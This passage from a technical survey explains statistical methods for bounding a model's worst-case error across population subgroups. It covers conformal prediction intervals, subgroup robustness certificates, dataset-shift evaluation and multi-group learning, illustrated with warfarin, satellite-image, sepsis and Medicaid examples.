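A prediction interval is a range that should contain the label, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg". The zero-one loss is 1 if the interval misses the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a doctor wants the interval to miss at most a fraction a of the time in every covariate group that makes up at least a share α of the population, whatever the distribution of the data.

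The joint worst-case bound for zero-one loss, min(e/α, 1), gives a crude way to limit the miss rate in every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. If the overall miss rate e is at most aα, no such group has a miss rate above a. For example, to keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the overall miss rate must be at most 0.5%.

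Barber and colleagues show that no method can do essentially better. Let Len(b) be the shortest average length of an interval that misses at most a share b of the time, for someone who knows the distribution. When the covariates are continuous, any method with the guarantee has an expected length of at least

min over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − a)/(1 − ca) × Len(caα).

At c = 1, this is the length of the crude solution, Len(aα). A smaller c corresponds to randomly giving a longer interval most of the time and an empty one otherwise. These intervals also satisfy the guarantee, but the empty ones are useless to a patient.

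If the label is a known function of the covariates plus standard normal noise, an interval of length 3.92 has a 5% miss rate for every patient. By direct calculation, the minimum for a = 0.05 and α = 0.1 occurs at c = 1, where the length is 5.61. Any method with the distribution-free guarantee must therefore produce intervals that are on average at least 43% longer than 3.92, even though the shorter intervals would be adequate for this population. For 1% groups, they must be at least 78% longer.

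The proof shows that protecting every covariate group also means protecting every group selected on covariates and labels together:

1. Take any joint group with share at least α, such as patients whose outcomes are extreme for their covariates. Draw a very large number of cases from inside the group and the same number from outside, and treat them as a new population. Weight the cases so that the joint group keeps its original share.
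2. Every case in the new population has different covariates, so a list of covariate values identifies the joint group exactly. In this population it is a covariate group, and the guarantee covers it.
3. A sample from the new population looks like a sample from the original one unless it contains the same case twice. With a large enough list, the chance of this is negligible. The guarantee must therefore hold for the joint group in the original population too.

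Without smoothness, a covariate-only certificate therefore has to be as pessimistic as the joint one. The smoothness assumption allows a less pessimistic certificate by ruling out populations in which each person's covariates uniquely identify a good or bad outcome. At a fixed sample size, the assumption rules out less as the number of covariates grows.

Earlier work showed that guaranteeing the miss rate at every individual covariate value leads to intervals of infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for conditional means and medians, which are relevant because the conditional risk is itself a conditional mean.

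Barber and colleagues also show that useful guarantees become possible if only a sufficiently simple family of covariate groups counts.

### Defining groups by fewer covariates

A modeller can reduce the dimension by leaving some covariates out of the definition of a group. Duchi and colleagues give the example of image datasets in which geographic location is the main concern. Groups can then depend on location alone, and the method treats the remaining covariates as part of the label. The model can still use every covariate to make predictions.

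Defining the groups by only some of the covariates does not improve the rate in the main theorem, because the rate proved there depends on the combined dimension of the covariates and the label, which stays at d + 1 when a covariate is moved from one to the other. But for a fixed model, the estimator needs only the group-defining covariates and the loss. If three of 50 covariates define the groups, regressing the loss on those three has a rate of n^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data, instead of 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much with all 50.

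In exchange, the guarantee covers fewer groups. If a model performs badly for people with a rare medical condition, and that condition is one of the 47 covariates left out, the reported worst-case risk can be low even though the dataset records who has the condition.

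## Checking a finished model and limiting which groups count

Checking a finished model is easier than training a robust one because a check has to estimate the worst-case risk for only one model, using one loss per case. A training method has to estimate it well for every candidate model, or it may pick one that looks good only by luck. Duchi and colleagues' marginal training method also adds n² variables, whereas a check needs only an ordinary regression of the loss on the attributes that define groups. The check uses data the model has never seen, so it still works for a large network whose training losses are all near zero.

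Li, Namkoong and Xia develop such a check in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They let groups depend on chosen attributes, such as age and region, which they call Z (in earlier sections, Z stood for the loss). Z can leave out some of the model's inputs and include facts the model never uses. They estimate the CVaR of m(Z), the expected loss given Z. As before, dropping an attribute can lower this risk but never raise it, and leaves a simpler function to estimate.

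### Choosing the group on one part and measuring it on another

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the evaluation data into K equal parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a regression m̂ that predicts the loss from Z, and find the threshold q̂ that a share α of its predictions exceed.
3. On the part set aside, average the highest share α of the predicted losses.
4. Correct the result by adding the average of (ℓ − m̂(Z))/α over the cases with predictions above q̂, counting all other cases as zero.
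5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the K results.

If exactly a share α of the set-aside cases lies above q̂, the third and fourth steps together give the average observed loss of those cases. The regression identifies the worst group, and the losses on fresh cases measure how badly the model performs on it.

Suppose a lender's model has the following error rates, with Z consisting of age and region.

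| Applicants | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, rural | 5% | 40% |
| Under 25, urban | 10% | 25% |
| 25 to 40, rural | 15% | 15% |
| 25 to 40, urban | 30% | 8% |
| Over 40 | 40% | 4% |

At α = 0.15, the worst group is everyone under 25, with an error rate of 30%. Suppose the first half of the data happens to give predicted error rates of 46% for rural applicants under 25 and 27% for urban ones. The average prediction across the group is then 33.3%. If the second half shows the true rates of 40% and 25%, the correction subtracts 3.3 points and gives 30%.

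The correction can't fix a wrong choice of group. If the regression ranks rural applicants aged 25 to 40 above urban applicants under 25, the procedure measures a group with an error rate of only 23.3%. On average, the corrected estimate equals the true risk of the chosen group, so apart from sampling error it can understate the worst-case risk but not overstate it.

### Reporting the whole curve

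A reviewer who doesn't want to choose a single α can plot the worst-case risk against α. The table gives this curve for the lender, along with the joint worst-case error. For zero-one loss, the joint worst-case error depends only on the average error, which is 10.75% here.

| Minimum fraction α | Worst group by age and region | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 21.5% |
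| 0.3 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.15 | 30.0% | 71.7% |
| 0.05 | 40.0% | 100% |

If the lender requires an error rate of at most 20%, the curve crosses that limit at α = 0.36, so every group defined by age and region that contains at least 36% of applicants meets the requirement. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this minimum size a certificate of robustness, and a lower value is better. Many smaller groups may also meet the requirement, but at least one group just below 36% does not. With the joint risk, the minimum size would be 54%.

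The crossing point is sensitive to errors in the worst-case risk where the curve is flat. Near α = 0.36, an error of 1.4 percentage points moves it by about 4 points. The theorem for the certificate has the same form. It bounds the relative error in the crossing point by the error in α times the worst-case risk, divided by the average excess of the predicted losses over the threshold. That average excess shrinks as α does, so certificates for very small groups are the least reliable.

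To account for sampling error, the reviewer can plot an upper confidence limit for each α, start at α = 1, and move down until the limit first exceeds the standard. Checking many values of α requires no adjustment, because the reviewer can claim too small a size only if the limit fails at the true crossing point, which happens with no more than its stated probability.

A reviewer can also start with a group that matters and set α to its share. In a dataset of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia chose α = 5% because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The guarantee then also covers other groups of similar size.

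### How good the regression has to be

Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the error of the corrected estimate is of order n^(−1/2) and approximately normal under three main conditions. The loss must have limited variance given Z. The conditional risk must have a positive density at the threshold, so that no large block of cases sits exactly there. Finally, the largest error of m̂ at any value of Z must shrink faster than n^(−1/3), as must the error in the threshold. The standard error is then about

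√(Var[(m(Z) − η)₊] + Var[1{m(Z) ≥ η}(ℓ − m(Z))])/(α√n),

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first variance comes from sampling the attributes and the second from noise in the individual losses. For the lender with n = 10,000 and α = 0.15, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points.

The regression can be less accurate than the final estimate because its mistakes matter only near the threshold. If m̂ is never wrong by more than ε, it can put a case on the wrong side of the threshold only when the case's true conditional risk is within 2ε of the threshold. The share of such cases in the population is proportional to ε, and replacing one with another changes the loss by at most a few ε, so the bias is of order ε²/α. This calculation suggests that an ε below n^(−1/4) would make the bias negligible, and that n^(−1/3) is stricter than necessary.

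Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet. The rate given earlier for estimating a Lipschitz function of d attributes is n^(−1/3) for one continuous attribute and n^(−1/4) for two. With more than two, the n^(−1/2) guarantee requires a conditional risk that is smoother than Lipschitz, and the published condition is that the smoothness β exceeds d. If Z has only a few possible values, as in the lender example, the regression is easy but the density condition fails. Adding small random noise to the predictions fixes this but introduces a small bias.

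Li, Namkoong and Xia also give bounds for finite samples. One depends on the complexity of the class of regressions. Another, which they call dimension-free, replaces complexity with the regression's measured error on new data, so it can apply to deep networks. For losses between 0 and B, the bound contains the term

(2CB/α) × (2K ln(2/δ)/n)^(1/4),

with an unspecified constant C. If C = B = 1, α = 0.05, K = 2 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 7.8 at n = 10,000 and falls below the maximum loss only at about 38 million cases. The bound also includes the distance between the true conditional risk and the best function in the regression class, which nobody can observe. The dimension of Z can therefore return through that distance. In the earlier example with 50 yes-or-no attributes, a regression that finds no pattern looks equally good in both populations.

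Löhr and colleagues (2026) warn that, in practice, estimated outcome probabilities are prone to error in the tail, where a tail average is most sensitive to it. Their sample formula also rounds αn up to a whole number of cases, which lowers the estimate in small samples. The 2026 face-analysis results described earlier may instead overstate how badly the worst subgroup fares. Choosing the subgroup on one part of the data and scoring it on another would remove that bias.

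### Warfarin doses and satellite images

The warfarin data cover 4,788 patients. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared linear regression, ridge regression and two tree-based methods at predicting the square root of the best dose, with every recorded feature in Z. The linear model's curve stayed close to the others down to α = 5%, which supports choosing it for its simplicity. But for all four models, the loss in the worst 5% was up to about six times the average. With so many attributes and only about 240 patients in the worst 5%, the regression of loss on Z may have missed groups on which the models differ.

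Their second study tests whether the check can predict which model will keep performing well on later data. The models classified satellite images into 62 types of land use. They were trained on images taken up to 2013, and the later test used images from 2016 to 2018. One family of models started from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the others started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table pairs models with nearly equal accuracy and average loss on the earlier images.

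| Model | Average loss, early images | Worst-case loss, α = 0.1 | Average loss, later images | Accuracy, later images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first version | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 40% |
| CLIP, second version | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 45% |

In the main comparison, four models had an accuracy of about 60% on the early images. One of the ImageNet models had the lowest average loss, at 2.44 compared with 2.78 for CLIP, but CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss. On the later images, CLIP's accuracy was 56% and the others' was between 51% and 53%. All the models did worst in Africa, where CLIP's accuracy was 38% and the others' was between 31% and 33%.

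The worst-case check therefore picked the right model, but Li, Namkoong and Xia had deliberately made the models hard to tell apart by average loss. They rescaled CLIP's confidence to raise its average loss from 1.6 to the highest average among the other models. Comparing the original average losses would also have led to choosing CLIP. Lowering confidence also reduces the log loss on the worst mistakes, so part of CLIP's advantage in the tail may come from the rescaling. The rescaling does not affect the accuracy figures, because it leaves the predicted categories unchanged.

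Every model's worst-case loss was much higher when Z included the true category than when it included only year and region. The regression also underestimated the most extreme losses, consistent with the direction of error described above. It underestimated them more for an ImageNet model than for CLIP, so the true gap between the two was probably larger.

### Changing a hospital's practice without changing its patients

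A shift in Z can change many things at once. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, asked how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered tests differently for the same patients. Letting all the covariates shift did not answer this question, because the worst group had a very different age distribution from the hospital's patients.

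Their solution is to divide the variables into some that keep their distribution, F, and some that may shift given F, called W. Within each value of F, the method takes the worst share α according to W, and it then averages these tails over F:

worst-case risk = E[CVaR at α of m(W, F), given F].

Subbaswamy and colleagues write 1 − α for the group's share. The selected patients must have the same distribution of F as everyone else, which can only lower the worst-case risk compared with free selection on W and F. This restriction also hides any group on which the model performs poorly because of F itself, just as the average of tails missed the neglected patients in hospital A.

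In their study, the model diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They evaluated it on 10,000 patients from one hospital, where 11% received a certain test. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering shift. At a share of 0.39, the worst group had a test rate of 23%, the same as at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated worst-case accuracy and well inside its 95% confidence interval.

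Such estimates are rarely compared with results from a real new setting, though this comparison covers only one pair of hospitals. A reviewer without data from the second hospital would not have known to look at 0.39. Accuracy is also a crude measure here. Only 2.1% of patients in the original dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time. A more basic limit, which Subbaswamy and colleagues point out, is that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model handles events that occur only in intensive care.

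Their estimator uses the same kind of correction and splitting, but estimates the threshold as a separate function of F. According to Li, Namkoong and Xia, this leaves a first-order error and the published proof is wrong. A direct calculation supports the estimator, at least when the conditional risk has no jumps at the threshold. A small error in the threshold has no first-order effect, as with the ordinary sample CVaR, and the correction cancels the first-order effect of errors in the predicted loss. The proof may still need repair.

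### The worst-case effect of a treatment

The same tail average applies to treatment effects. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask whether a study's finding would still hold if different people received the treatment. They replace the conditional risk with the average treatment effect among people with covariates X, and average it over the share α of people for whom the treatment works worst.

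Suppose that negative effects are good, and that conditional effects are normally distributed with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The treatment helps on average, but over the worst 90% of the population its average effect is harmful, at about +0.095. (Jeong and Namkoong print 0.184, which does not follow from their definition.)

Estimation is harder for a treatment effect than for a loss because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. The method uses the covariates to predict both outcomes and each person's probability of receiving the treatment. The correction gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given their covariates. The result is causal only if the covariates account for every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and everyone had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. If these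 conditions hold and the predictions are accurate enough, the error is of order n^(−1/2), and Jeong and Namkoong prove that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

They studied whether enrolment in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, made people more likely to have visited a doctor in the past two weeks. In 2009 survey data covering 82,993 people and 396 covariates, the average effect was positive and significant at the 99% level, but the effect over the worst 80% of the population was not significant. In later years the average effect also lost significance, as groups with larger effects became a smaller part of the population. The worst-case result was therefore a useful early warning, although a non-significant result does not mean the effect was absent, and enrolment was not random.

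A second study used a randomised survey question. Calling public spending "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" made respondents more likely to say that the government spent too much. Among 20,783 respondents, this effect remained significant even for the worst 20%.

The variance formula can also help choose the size of a new study. To detect a worst-case effect of size ε with 80% power at the 5% level, a study needs about 6.2σ²/ε² participants, where σ² is the large-sample variance at the chosen α. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, the part of σ² due to that noise grows like 1/α, so protecting a 20% group requires about five times as many participants as estimating the average.

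### Naming the groups in advance

A modeller can list a family of groups, which may overlap, instead of covering every group defined by Z. This approach needs no smoothness assumption, and the family can be very large. For example, fifty yes-or-no attributes give about 162,000 groups defined by at most three attributes. If each group has 500 evaluation cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6 percentage points on a single group's error rate at 95% confidence. Making the margin hold for all 162,000 groups at once only roughly doubles it, to about 12.5 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of groups.

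Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, show that training can have the same logarithmic dependence. They seek a single predictor whose loss on every listed group is at most slightly above that of the best model for that group in a class H. Unlike a limit on the worst risk, this standard doesn't penalise a predictor for errors that no model in H could avoid. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found "worst" hard to define on clinical data because the best achievable performance differed between groups. Small groups with few events also made its estimates imprecise. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) uses a weaker benchmark that compares every group with one worst-group figure, so a group with unavoidably high loss can set a lax standard for the rest.

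One model from H may not be able to meet Rothblum and Yona's standard. No single line serves two groups that need different separating lines, so the predictor must be able to combine models. When groups overlap, giving each group its own model is not enough. The standard also requires a suitable loss. For the losses Rothblum and Yona cover, the best prediction for a person must depend only on that person's features and label probabilities, not on the rest of the population. An average of individual losses meets this condition, but the average of the false positive and false negative rates does not.

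Tosh and Hsu, in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021), give two kinds of algorithm. The first produces a decision list, such as "if the applicant is under 25, use model A; otherwise, if rural, use model B". One can build such a list by repeatedly finding a group on which some model beats the current list by at least ε, and putting that rule at the front. If every group has share at least α, each new rule lowers the average loss by at least αε, so for losses between 0 and 1 the list needs at most 1/(αε) rules. Allowing for lists of that length gives an error of order

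(log(|H||G|)/(αn_g))^(1/3),

where |H| and |G| are the numbers of models and groups, and n_g is the number of training cases in the group. The second algorithm is more complicated but improves this to order √(log(|H||G|)/n_g). Someone who knew in advance which group mattered, and trained on it alone, would get √(log|H|/n_g).

Ignoring constants, these expressions are about 0.94 for the list, 0.20 for the second algorithm and 0.17 for training on the known group, with a million models, 1,000 groups, α = 0.05 and 500 cases in the group. Covering all 1,000 groups therefore need only raise the value from 0.17 to 0.20, but the simple list uses data much less efficiently. Tosh and Hsu show that this loss of efficiency is avoidable if every group has a model that makes no errors on it.

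### Prediction intervals for listed groups

A fixed family also avoids the impossibility result for prediction intervals. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès use one in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). The idea is to give each case a score for how far its label lies from the prediction, and to let the largest acceptable score depend on the groups to which the case belongs. The interval for a new case then works as follows:

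1. Try a possible label y and add the new case, with that label, to a set of past cases.
2. Fit a threshold for the scores by quantile regression. The threshold for a case is the sum of one constant for each group that contains it.
3. Keep y if its score is at or below the threshold, and repeat for other labels.

For a target miss rate *a*, the regression leaves at most a fraction *a* of each group's scores above the threshold. If more were above it, raising that group's constant slightly would improve the fit. The new case is interchangeable with the past cases, so the probability that its label's score is above the threshold, given its group, is also at most *a*. This holds for any data distribution, even if the groups overlap.

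If no scores are tied, the thresholds can pass through at most k of them, where k is the number of constants. The miss rate in a group is therefore at least a − k/((n + 1)p), where a is the target miss rate, n is the number of past cases and p is the group's share. With ten groups, 10,000 past cases and a 5% target, a group with a 5% share has a miss rate between 3% and 5%, so the intervals are not too cautious.

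The same argument covers shifts that reweight the population gradually. For example, if the threshold can also include a multiple of age, the guarantee holds in a population that over-represents people in proportion to their age. If the class of functions is very flexible, the regression needs a penalty to stop it from fitting every score, and the penalty makes the guarantee approximate.

### When the harmed group is outside the family

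A guarantee for each group in a listed family does not cover combinations of those groups, on which the model can still perform badly. Suppose two independent yes-or-no attributes each split the population in half, and a model is always wrong for people with exactly one of them and always right for everyone else. Every group defined by a single attribute has an error rate of 50%, but the people with exactly one attribute, who make up half the population, have an error rate of 100%. A check with both attributes in Z would find this group, which a family of single-attribute groups would miss.

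Rothblum and Yona note that someone who wanted to discriminate could exploit this by deleting the features that identify a group, or by choosing a class H that contains only models that perform badly on that group. The choice of groups and models therefore needs scrutiny too. If a harmed group lies inside a listed group, the only guarantee for it is a crude bound from the listed group's average error. For example, a harmed group that makes up a tenth of a listed group with a 5% error rate could have an error rate as high as 50%.
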